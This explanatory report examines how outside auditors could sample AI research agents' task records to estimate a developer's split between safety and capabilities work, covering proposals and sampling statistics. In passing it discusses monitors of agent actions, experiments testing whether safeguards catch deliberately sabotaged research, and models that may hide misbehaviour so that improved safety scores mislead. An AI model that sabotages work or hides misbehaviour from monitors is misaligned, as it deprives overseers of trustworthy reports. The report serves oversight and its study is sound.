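# Sampling audits of AI research agents' task records inside AI developers

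## Research agents, their task records and the idea of auditing a sample

A sampling audit of task records could let an outside assessor estimate how an AI developer divides its automated research between making AI systems safer and making them more capable. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now assign a good deal of their own research and engineering to AI systems, and each assignment leaves a record on the company's computers. Nobody could read every record, but an auditor could read a random sample, sort the tasks by purpose and infer the proportions in the whole. No one appears to have published a complete scheme for doing this, though parts of one can be found in proposals, the developers' counts of their own activity, and a few outside reviews.

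### What research agents do

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research or engineering tasks inside a developer with limited human direction. Unlike a simple chatbot, it opens files, writes and runs code, starts experiments on the computing cluster, reads the results and decides what to try next. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff were copying short snippets of code out of a chat window a few years ago, and its agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents.

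*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the two jobs that drive research at most leading AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, look for bugs and assemble datasets. When the experts behind the report met in July 2025, AI seemed to help most with the engineering. It has since taken on some of the scientists' work too. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, of which two human researchers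 had earlier closed about 23%.

The main public source of figures is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Raj, citing it in *AI is now building AI*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The number of agents running at one moment is a poor guide to how many tasks they finish. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion agent decisions from the same month. If all of them came from that platform, each running agent made roughly a thousand decisions a day, so the trace of even a modest assignment can be very long.

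The records needed for an audit therefore exist, at least for a while. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes two layers of monitoring at Anthropic. One automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Another reviews the activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. Both look for dangerous behaviour, so an auditor who wanted to know what the work was for would have to examine the same records separately.

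### One assignment and its record

In this invented example, a researcher suspects that one of her company's reward models overrates long answers. (A reward model grades another model's answers during training, and the trained model learns to produce whatever earns high grades.) She instructs an agent to test her suspicion and, if it is correct, to train a reward model without the flaw. She adds a project name and a spending limit, then goes to a meeting.

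The agent splits the job. One helper agent collects the company's earlier notes on the problem. Another writes 2,000 pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths. A third runs the pairs through the reward model and finds that the longer answer usually scores higher. A fourth starts to train a corrected version and discovers that the data loader, the program that feeds data to the processors, is slow. It tells a fifth to make the loader faster and keep the existing tests passing. By evening the researcher has a two-page summary and a new reward model.

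The company now holds six task records from her one assignment. A task record is what the company's systems keep about one assignment to an agent. The story and the fields in this table are hypothetical, and the fields are a guess at what a developer might store.

| Part of the record | In the invented case | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Find out whether the reward model overrates length" | The reason, which the researcher may have given only in conversation |
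| Who or what gave it | The researcher once, other agents five times | A link from a helper's record back to her request |
| The project | The name she typed | Any meaning to an outsider, if the name is a code word |
| The steps taken | Files opened, commands run, messages between agents | Older steps, if the system trims long logs |
| The compute used | Processor time for the six agents | The training run, if the cluster keeps separate accounts |
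| The output | The summary, the new reward model, the faster loader | What people later did with them |

The fifth helper's record shows the difficulty because, on its own, it describes routine engineering. Only the chain of instructions connects it to a worry about how the company trains its models. Anthropic seems to have met a similar limit. To measure how much of its research is done by its AI model, Claude, it used Slack messages and other documents as well as work records.

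### Four labels

Alignment work is research meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The project on weak models supervising strong ones is an example.

Developers usually report the wider category of safety work, which includes alignment work as well as monitoring and safeguards against misuse. A monitor that blocks an agent's dangerous action counts as safety work even though it doesn't change the agent's aims.

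Capabilities work is research meant to make models more able, or cheaper to train and run. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make the training code for a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. An agent that speeds up a flagship model's training code is clearly doing capabilities work.

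Mixed-purpose work serves both ends, or has purposes that nobody can separate. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours. A repair like that helps everyone with jobs on the cluster, presumably including safety researchers. The invented reward model is another example, because a grader that doesn't reward padding brings the trained model closer to what its makers wanted and also makes it a better product.

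Researchers define "AI R&D" differently. Toner and colleagues use it to mean work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes safety and security research. Under the narrower definition, work that only improves safety is not AI R&D, so it hardly makes sense to ask what share of AI R&D goes to safety.

### Why the split matters

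Many copies of an automated researcher can run around the clock if there is enough computing power. Chan and colleagues expect this to speed up both safety and capabilities research to some degree, but perhaps not equally, because safety is harder to measure. An agent can check whether it has made a training program faster by timing it, but when it tries to make a model honest, a better score could just mean that the model, which may hide its misbehaviour, has become better at hiding it. If capabilities research pulls ahead for this reason, models could become dangerous before the safeguards are ready.

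The weak-supervisor project offers evidence both for and against that worry. The agents did very well once people had turned an alignment problem into a measurable score. But the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models, and this kind of gap between a score and what it is meant to measure makes safety research hard to automate. Faster safety research could also have a downside. Chan and colleagues note that an impression of adequate progress on safety could encourage developers to take more risks.

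A count of effort cannot settle any of this, because effort does not always produce progress. It would at least show where the automated labour goes, which outsiders currently have little means of checking. Toner and colleagues say public knowledge of the subject depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Similarly, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside the laboratories, so observers and policymakers struggle to judge how fast it is moving.

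He was responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. They also found that people still direct the research and use AI largely as an assistant, with signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR studied the pace of research, which is a separate question from how the agents' effort is divided between safety and capabilities.

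### Units of effort

Measuring how much of the agents' effort goes to alignment requires choosing a unit of effort. Suppose a developer's agents complete 100 tasks in a week, each either alignment or capabilities work.

| Unit | Alignment | Capabilities | Alignment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Compute, in dollars | 600 | 11,400 | 5% |
| Tokens, in millions | 12 | 18 | 40% |
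| Equivalent human hours | 150 | 450 | 25% |

The table is consistent. The alignment agents spent the week reading long transcripts, which uses many tokens but few processors, while a handful of capabilities tasks launched training runs that used many processors.

Counting tasks is the simplest method and the easiest to distort. It gives a five-minute repair the same weight as a week-long project, and the count depends on how the agents divide their work. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which could count as one task or more than 800. The invented reward-model job could likewise count as one assignment or six records.

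Compute is the processing a task uses, including any training runs the agent starts. An auditor can use compute-weighted shares to see which kinds of work get the scarce machines, but work that needs few machines will look small by this measure. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its own figures for safety's share of compute, saying that safety research can take a great deal of time without using as much computing power as training a frontier model.

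Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Token counts track the agent's own work more closely, but they leave out the experiments it launches, and a large model uses far more compute per token than a small one.

Equivalent human hours, the time a skilled person would have needed, come closest to what most people mean by effort, but someone has to estimate them. The engineer who oversaw the 800 fixes thought a person would have taken four years, and a single guess that large could outweigh everything else in a sample. The weak-supervisor project has no good estimate. The agents used 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. The two human researchers worked for about a week and got much less far, so nobody knows how many human hours would have matched the agents' result.

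Chan and colleagues also propose measures of a company's human workforce, such as how researchers spend their time, how many people work on each team, and how the company divides its spending between computing and labour. These measures help show how far automation has gone, but not what the agents are working on.

An auditor need not settle on one unit. The same sample can yield all four shares, provided that the records hold the figures.

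### The audit in five steps

1. **Obtain the full list.** The sampling frame is the full list of task records from which the auditor draws. Any task missing from it has no chance of selection, however large the sample. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents covers its "most-used" platform, which implies that there are others, and a frame built from one platform would leave their work out.

2. **Draw a sample.** The auditor makes the selection at random, so that the developer cannot steer it. Before that, the auditor has to decide whether the list consists of people's original assignments or of every subtask that one agent hands to another.

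3. **Read.** For each selected task the auditor reads the instruction, the steps and the output, and where possible the request that set off the chain.

4. **Label.** A labelling rubric, the written rules for assigning a task to a category, tells the reader what to do with a case like the data loader. The reader may be a person or a model. Chan and colleagues suggest automatic classifiers, one to tag the jobs that staff and agents submit to the computing cluster and another to tag the agents' logs. Anthropic has already done something comparable for a different purpose. As IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports, it sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, messages and documents and arranged them under 542 headings. Claude then studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

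5. **Estimate.** If 180 of 1,000 tasks in a simple random sample are alignment work, the estimated share of tasks is 18%, with a margin of error that depends on the size and design of the sample. For a compute-weighted share, the auditor adds up the compute of those 180 tasks and divides it by the compute of all 1,000.

### What records add to a total by department

A developer could answer the question with less effort by publishing how much compute each department uses. Chan and colleagues think that companies probably track their compute closely already, for budgeting and planning. Their proposal would instead divide compute by activity, with categories for several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, running models for customers, and running models inside the company. The compute that research agents use to think and write falls under the last category. A total for that category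 would show how much compute the agents used, but not what they were doing.

Breaking down total compute by department is useful only to the extent that departments do the work their names suggest. The researcher with the doubtful reward model might be on a safety team or on the team preparing the next product, and the ledger would classify the same job differently in each case. An infrastructure team's compute serves every team. With task records, an auditor could read the instruction behind a job instead of relying on which team paid for it, and could see whether a person or another agent gave that instruction. The records would also show small jobs, including alignment work that uses too little compute to show in a departmental total.

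Task records are more intrusive to audit than compute totals, and a sample of them only estimates what a ledger counts in full. The two methods work best together. If the auditor scales up the compute in the sampled records and the result is well short of the ledger's figure for the same activities, some work is probably missing from the list the sample was drawn from.

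## What has been proposed, and the argument for each design

Five published designs would each supply part of an audit of task records. None would require an auditor to draw a random sample of the agents' tasks and sort them by purpose, though someone may have proposed that elsewhere. Two would produce figures and leave others to decide how to respond. The other three would tie consequences to the findings, so errors would do more harm.

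### Metrics, and who checks them

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for automated AI research, most of which developers would have to collect themselves. Some come from experiments, such as one in which staff instruct a model to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the company's systems and count how often the company's safeguards catch the sabotage. Others come from surveys of researchers, logs of daily operations, budgets, and personnel records.

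Several of the metrics compare how much AI helps safety research and capabilities research, but not how much effort each gets. For example, a survey might find that AI tools save twelve hours a week for each member of the pre-training team, which runs the first and largest stage of a model's training, but only four for each member of the safety team. That gap would be worrying, but it wouldn't show how many agents either team was running.

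The metric closest to task sampling measures defects in the work a company's AI systems produce. The company would take random samples of that work, such as proposed code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring a training run. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, any defects, how serious they were and when someone found them. The company would then report what proportion of the items had defects and how long the defects went unnoticed.

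An audit of purpose would draw and read a sample in the same way, but would also record what the work was for. Chan and colleagues do not propose recording this. Their classifiers for cluster jobs and agent logs could perhaps identify it, but they meant those classifiers to sort compute by stage of research. A sample of finished outputs would also leave out failed tasks, which use compute too. If safety research fails more often than routine engineering, such a sample would understate the amount of safety research.

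Chan and colleagues grade each metric by how sensitive it would be to disclose. They rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, because a rival could learn from it how much compute a company has and how productive its research is. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pre-training. For figures like these, Chan and colleagues would limit access to a small group, such as outside auditors or key government officials. They also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect secrets, but they would also conceal a developer that devoted almost no compute to safety.

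Secrecy makes checking the figures more important. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies could understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or collect the data under a standard protocol. If the figure were the share of work devoted to safety, companies would presumably be tempted to overstate it.

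It is less clear how anyone should act on the results. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, ask what value of such a metric would show that the risk had become excessive. Chan and colleagues set no such value and concede that many of their metrics describe automation that has already happened, so the best time to act may have passed by the time the metrics look bad. In their defence, nobody yet knows where a sensible limit would lie, and collecting the data for a few years is one way to find out.

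Anthropic's plan is more specific about access. In its September 2026 post, the company proposed measuring how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to the access its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as these three. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish describes the plan as separate from METR's review, which began earlier in the year.

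The compute measurement relates most directly to where the agents' effort goes. It includes safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, which was about 12% in one week of July, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An evaluator could monitor that figure in two ways. She could accept the company's categories and recalculate the total, which would catch an arithmetic error or a missing cluster. Or she could examine individual tasks counted in the total and check whether each one belonged there, which would catch an overly broad definition of safety. Anthropic's commitment to have evaluators "monitor key metrics" is compatible with either method, and the access it describes should be enough for both.

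Anthropic hopes other companies will publish comparable numbers. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company believes any frontier developer could reproduce its index of automation from the developer's own data, with a third party validating the result. Business Today notes that Anthropic also acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Two developers could publish the same safety share and mean different things by it. For now, Anthropic decides what counts as safety and is not obliged to change course at any particular figure. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which reports similar metrics, has proposed thresholds that would trigger limits.

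### Asking staff to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of audit, in which the auditor tests the researchers and there is a firm consequence. They worry that agents now produce code and experiments faster than people can read them, so a researcher may approve work she doesn't understand.

An independent auditor, preferably one who works inside the developer, follows research as it happens and picks a contribution to examine. A contribution is a meaningful piece of work for which a person or team is accountable, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. It may include hundreds of agent runs. After studying the contribution, the auditor may call a meeting where the staff responsible have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

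The auditor expects staff to have a thorough grasp of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that led to it, and to know the main findings and the analysis behind them well. The auditor doesn't expect them to understand why a model behaves as it does internally any better than the industry as a whole, which understands little about this. Nobody has to know everything, as long as someone on the team understands each key aspect.

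If the team fails, it stops developing the contribution and holds back any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. The team can appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release and must withdraw the affected releases and adopt further safeguards.

As evidence for the underlying worry, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, were not significantly more efficient. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human reviewers made fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. The experiments are the better evidence, because the drop in comments could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention or just that more of the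 code is routine and leaves little to discuss. Open-source projects may also differ from research inside a company.

A team could get full marks on this audit while working only on capabilities. Auditors also couldn't use the contributions they examine to calculate what share of the company's research is capabilities work, because they choose contributions for their importance, and important contributions may be unlike the rest. If fourteen of twenty important-seeming contributions turned out to be capabilities work, capabilities work would not necessarily make up 70% of the company's research.

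Two features would still be useful in an audit of purpose. One is that the unit is a whole contribution. Bodkin and colleagues would treat all six records of the hypothetical reward-model job as one piece of work, and would attribute it to the researcher because she directed it and accepted the result.

The other is the interview, in which the researcher could explain in a minute why her fifth helper was speeding up a data loader. She might also give a flattering account, so an auditor would want to compare what she said with the chain of instructions. Staff who know they could be interviewed may also behave better. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. If the effect carries over, staff would keep better track of why they launched their agents, even for tasks that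 no auditor picks.

### Moving resources between kinds of research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considers the word "pace" too vague to act on. It proposes first specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, incentives should then shift its resources towards safer uses.

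IFP says companies could put that compute and staff into spreading existing capabilities, by running models for customers and building new applications, or into research that makes further automation safer. That research covers both the safety of the models and society's resilience, including better defences against the harm that new capabilities could do.

This scheme would require measuring whether a company's research has crossed the threshold and, afterwards, where the resources went. A sample of task records could help with both, but the labels would differ from those an alignment audit needs. For the first measurement, tasks would be labeled by risk, and some alignment research might count as risky, such as a project that let powerful agents redesign their successors' training with little supervision. For the second, many uses besides alignment would be acceptable. A company could satisfy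 IFP's aim by moving a third of its research compute to paying customers, without adding any alignment tasks.

The argument for a conditional rule is partly political. People disagree about how far automation will speed up AI progress, and IFP hopes that concrete thresholds would let them compromise. Sceptics give up little by accepting a limit they expect no company to reach. IFP also fears that, without a prepared response, a frightening incident would lead to a cruder policy, such as a ban on new data centres.

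The difficulty is setting the thresholds. IFP accepts that researchers don't yet understand well how much automation will speed up research or what risks would come with it, and it leaves open whether the government should have any influence over where the resources go. For the nearer term, it mostly recommends preparation. Companies would publish more about trends and risks in automated research, Congress would legislate for transparency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would develop guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

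### A minimum share of compute for safety

The most definite numbers are in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group put together in roughly a week after the employees' letter and describes as tentative. It sets out four options for the US government:

1. Order a temporary pause in improving frontier models.
2. Set minimum shares of compute for serving outside customers and for safety research.
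3. Forbid companies to use a model in AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after its training ended.
4. Cap the risk that each company may run, and have outside assessors estimate it.

Under the third and fourth options, auditors would need to decide from what a model is doing whether it is conducting or assisting AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some iteration. This is easier than deciding whether the research serves safety. Speeding up the data loader, for example, counts as AI research whether or not the purpose is safety, at least under a broad definition that includes safety research. But if the rule made an exception for safety research, auditors would have to judge the purpose as well. The group suggests that a rule could avoid this by allowing safety research only on a compute allocation whose results the company must publish. Taken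 literally, that rule would make it illegal for a team to run even a small unpublished safety experiment on the company's other machines.

The second option bears most on how a developer divides its research. For example, the group suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research, including training. Companies could also meet the safety share by donating compute to safety nonprofits. The group would apply these levels at about the point when AI can fully automate software engineering.

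Some safety research will also make models more capable, so the real figure for capabilities would be higher than 5%. In its modelling, the group assumes that this spillover is worth another 5% of the company's compute, or a fifth of the 25% allocated to safety. The other rows in this table are calculated the same way, by adding the 5% for capabilities to whatever part of the safety allocation in effect also goes to capabilities.

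| Part of the safety compute that in effect advances capabilities | Effective compute for capabilities |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One fifth, as the AI Futures Project assumes | 10% |
| Half | 17.5% |
| All | 30% |

A company that passed off capabilities work as safety work throughout would have six times the intended budget for capabilities work. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to about 25% only when the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. For pilots, it recommends a minimum between 5% and 20%.

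The group doubts that a regulator could directly police the boundary between safety and capabilities research, because companies know far more about their research than any regulator does, and because it expects most research to mix the two. It would rather require companies to publish the work.

By default, the company would publish the results of everything it ran on the safety compute, along with the code. It could withhold some code under exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal the architecture of its models. A safety researcher who needed to keep more than that secret could appeal to outside auditors, who would decide case by case. The auditors would have the full original records of the safety work and instructions to make sure that any capabilities progress was made public. They would mostly have to count how much compute was used for work that the company had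 published.

The group also describes an alternative that it calls competitive with its preferred design. The safety research would stay inside the company. Auditors would verify that the compute was used for safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain by applying any capabilities insights from that research to its frontier models. The government would adjust the minimum according to the size of those gains, but the group doesn't say in which direction. Large gains could be a reason to lower the minimum, because safety compute would also speed up capabilities, or to raise it, because less of the allocation would be improving safety.

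### Publish the work or classify it

The argument for requiring publication is that it leaves a company little reason to disguise capabilities work as safety work. Suppose that its agents find a way to train models 10% more cheaply. The method would give the company an advantage over its rivals if it stayed secret. Once it is published, the rivals can use it too, though only the company paid for the search. The auditor therefore doesn't have to catch the disguise as it happens. Rivals and academics could also read the published work and would easily spot any blatant abuse.

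That argument is weaker under a compulsory minimum, because the company has to spend the compute anyway and capabilities work costs it no more than safety work would. A cheaper way to train models still saves the company money after its rivals have it too, and a developer with the largest computing cluster might profit more than its rivals from a shared method. Publication therefore removes the competitive advantage, which is probably most of the temptation to do capabilities work, but it doesn't give the company a reason to do good safety research.

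The exceptions could restore some of the advantage. If a finding works only with an architecture that the company may keep secret, rivals learn little from it. A long delay before publication would have a similar effect, because the company could use the method for months before anyone else saw it. The rule would need a publication deadline and strict auditors.

There is some evidence that the pressure would affect companies. Anthropic told METR that it had removed material from METR's review because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish similarly called the material commercially sensitive and said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A company that guards its methods this closely would hesitate to develop new ones on compute whose results it had to publish. The most serious objection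 to the rule is that the company would also keep its existing methods off that compute.

The AI Futures Project itself raises the objection that safety researchers often learn most from the systems the company trains and uses, but if they have to publish their code, the company may deny them access to its production code and best algorithms. The researcher whose reward model seems to favour long answers could examine the real model and disclose details that a rival could copy, or she could build a stand-in from public parts, publish everything, and learn less about the model that worried her. Anthropic's trouble extending its weak-supervisor result to production-scale models suggests that the loss could be considerable. That is only one project, though, and the difference in scale may explain the failure better than any difference in code.

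She could appeal to the auditors to keep the details of the reward model secret. They would then have to make sure that any capabilities progress in the job was still published. The faster data loader surely counts as capabilities progress, but the corrected reward model is mixed-purpose work and might or might not count. So the auditors would still have to classify work, but only on appeal. The publication rule saves them less work the more often researchers ask for exceptions, and those who work closest to production systems would ask most often.

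Publication has other drawbacks. Some safety research involves finding ways past a model's safeguards against misuse, and a detailed account of a weakness could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Foreign developers would also read the published work. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish all AI research if there were an international agreement. It limits the American rule to safety research, partly because it seems less desirable for one country alone to give away all its methods.

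Classification avoids these problems. Researchers can use the production code, nothing leaks, and the auditor can look at the systems the company is worried about. A random sample of task records could support something close to the first part of the auditor's job, verifying that the safety compute serves safety research. She could draw tasks from the safety allocation, label them, and estimate how much of the compute went to something else.

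The second part, estimating what the company gains from capabilities insights, is much harder from a sample. Most safety tasks will yield nothing that improves a frontier model, but one or two might yield a great deal. If one task in 5,000 contains the important insight, a random sample of 500 has a one in ten chance of including it. The auditor would do better to start from the changes made to the company's frontier models and trace which ones came from the safety allocation.

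Classification also does not reduce the incentive to cheat. A company that can keep its results secret gains the full value of any capabilities work it passes off as safety work. It also employs the people who write the instructions and explain the projects, and auditors who depend on those explanations could come under pressure to accept a generous reading. The AI Futures Project makes a related point about its own fourth option, saying that compute limits are better than risk estimates in one respect because corruption is easier to catch when the rule is clear-cut. It is easier to check whether a company has published something than whether the work was for safety.

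The publication rule looks better for research that doesn't need secret systems, because it relies less on the auditor's judgement and gives developers less to gain from cheating. For research on production systems, classifying tasks by purpose is hard to avoid, because requiring publication would push safety researchers towards less relevant experiments. The AI Futures Project's arrangement could accommodate both approaches, since its auditors would hold complete records of the safety work, including the parts kept from the public. They could check the published part mainly for completeness, then draw a random sample from the rest and label each task by purpose. The scheme would depend more on that sample as the secret part grew.

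## How much a sample of task records can establish

An auditor who reads a random sample of task records can calculate how far her estimate is likely to be from the truth, but the calculation covers only the error that comes from sampling. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample happens to differ from the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that could go wrong, such as misreading a document or using a procedure that doesn't suit the question. A larger sample doesn't reduce nonsampling risk, so an auditor could read every record on a developer's list and still get the wrong answer.

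### The margin of error

Suppose that 6% of the tasks on an invented developer's list are safety work, and the auditor draws 400 tasks at random. On average she would find 24 safety tasks, but 18 or 30 would be unremarkable. If p is the true share and n the number of tasks she draws, about 95% of her estimates will fall within this distance of the truth:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

p(1 − p) measures how much the tasks vary. It is zero when they are all alike and largest when half of them are safety work. Dividing it by n gives the variance of the estimate, and the square root of that is the standard error, a typical distance between the estimate and the true share. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. With p = 0.06 and n = 400, that margin is ±2.3 percentage points, so most samples would give an estimate of the developer's safety share between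 3.7% and 8.3%.

For a margin of error d, the auditor needs a sample of n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² tasks. A margin of ±1 point requires about 2,170 tasks, more than five times as many as a margin of ±2.3 points.

The auditor doesn't know p in advance. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, suggests assuming 50% when there is no better guess, because the variance is greatest at that value. This is safe but can make the sample larger than necessary. A margin of ±1 point would require reading about 9,600 tasks. Stevenson also warns that people confuse absolute and relative error. A contract with the invented developer that promised an estimate "within 10%" could mean within ten percentage points, which would require 22 tasks, or within a tenth of the 6% (0.6 points), which would require about 6,000.

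The PCAOB notes that the number of items on a list has virtually no effect on how many an auditor needs to sample, unless the list is very short. They would need about 400 records whether the agents had completed 50,000 tasks or 50 million.

Testing a claim can take fewer records than estimating a share. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor will tolerate a 5% rate of deviations from a rule and finds none in 60 items. If the true rate were 5%, she would have a 4.6% chance of finding none, so she may reasonably conclude that the rate is lower. She may not conclude this if she finds two or more deviations. Someone auditing an AI developer could use the same test on the developer's claim that no capabilities work is hidden in its safety allocation.

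*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies similar reasoning to customers who want to verify the computations an AI provider runs for them. If the provider has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation, a customer who checks 1% of the blocks has about a 65% chance of catching it. Since one discovery would destroy the provider's reputation, even light checking should deter cheating. Auditing the purpose of tasks is probably a weaker deterrent, because a developer can argue about whether speeding up a data loader was safety work, while an altered computation is hard to explain away.

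### Weighting tasks by compute

These margins are for the share of tasks. The compute-weighted share is harder to estimate, because a few tasks may use most of the compute.

In another invented case, a developer's agents complete 10,000 tasks in a month. A hundred large tasks use 1,000 GPU-hours each, and the other 9,900 use 10 each. (A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the processors that train and run AI models.) Safety work makes up 990 of the small tasks and two of the large ones. Safety's share is 9.9% by count (992 of 10,000 tasks) but 6.0% by compute (11,900 of 199,000 GPU-hours).

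A simple random sample of 200 tasks would contain two large ones on average, although large tasks use half the compute. About 96% of such samples would miss both large safety tasks. If a sample included one of them and two other large tasks, the estimated share of compute spent on safety would jump to about 24%.

The auditor can avoid this by making each task's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used, which the PCAOB lists as an accepted form of random selection. A sample of 200 would then contain about 100 large tasks. In effect, she picks GPU-hours at random and reads the task that used each one. The proportion of safety tasks in her sample therefore directly estimates safety's share of compute, and she can calculate the margin of error with the same formula.

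She could also read all 100 large tasks and draw 100 of the small ones at random. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which accepting sampling risk would not be justified, and to sample the rest. She would know that exactly 2% of the compute in large tasks went to safety, estimate a share of about 10% for the small tasks, and weight the two shares by the compute each group used.

| How the auditor picks 200 tasks | Large tasks in the sample | Margin around the true 6.0% |
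|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 2 | Roughly ±10 points |
| In proportion to compute | About 100 | ±3.3 points |
| All the large tasks and 100 small ones | 100 | ±2.9 points |

The ±10 is only a rough guide, because most estimates from a simple sample are a little too low and a few are far too high.

To estimate a share of tasks from a sample in which tasks had unequal chances of selection, an auditor has to weight each sampled task by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the compute-proportional sample contains 2 safety tasks among 100 large ones and 10 among 100 small ones. The unweighted count is 12 of 200, so safety tasks' share of compute is 6.0%. For their share of the number of tasks, she counts each small task 100 times, because it was 100 times less likely to be selected than a large one. That gives 1,002 of 10,100, or 9.9%. She can get both shares from one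 sample, but the margin for the share of tasks is about ±6 points, compared with ±4 from a simple sample of the same size.

The skew in this example is mild compared with that on real computing clusters. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster on which a single project developed Japanese medical language models. Single-machine jobs made up 76.9% of jobs but took up 1.8% of the GPU time, while the 3.3% of jobs that ran on 17 or more machines took up 73.3%. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that pretraining accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of GPU time on one of two clusters. These figures are for jobs rather than agents' tasks, but any task that launches a large training run will exceed the other tasks in GPU time by just as wide a margin.

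The agents' thinking and writing is also unevenly spread across sessions. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used coding agents. The median session cost $0.61 at list prices and the average was $9.70. The most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each, so they must account for at least 18% of the total cost.

The auditor needs the recorded usage for each task because she can't safely infer it from the kind of task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that when agents attempted the same coding problem several times, the most expensive attempt generally used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

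Weighting by compute also removes an easy way to cheat. If the invented developer had its agents split every safety task in two, safety's share by count would rise from 9.9% to 18%, but its share by compute would still be 6.0%.

### Tasks from the same project

An auditor may want to sample by project, since she has to learn a project's aims and code names before she can understand any of its tasks. Suppose she picks 20 of a developer's projects at random and reads 20 random tasks from each. If nearly all of a project's tasks serve the same purpose, she will learn little from the twentieth that she hadn't learned from the first.

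Statisticians call the resemblance between items in the same group the intracluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if tasks from the same project are no more alike than tasks from different projects, and 1 if they are identical. With m tasks from each project, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 tasks per project and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 400 tasks the auditor read therefore give her about as much information as 38 tasks drawn independently (400 / 10.5). For a true share of 6%, the margin is now about ±7.5 points, which is larger than the share.

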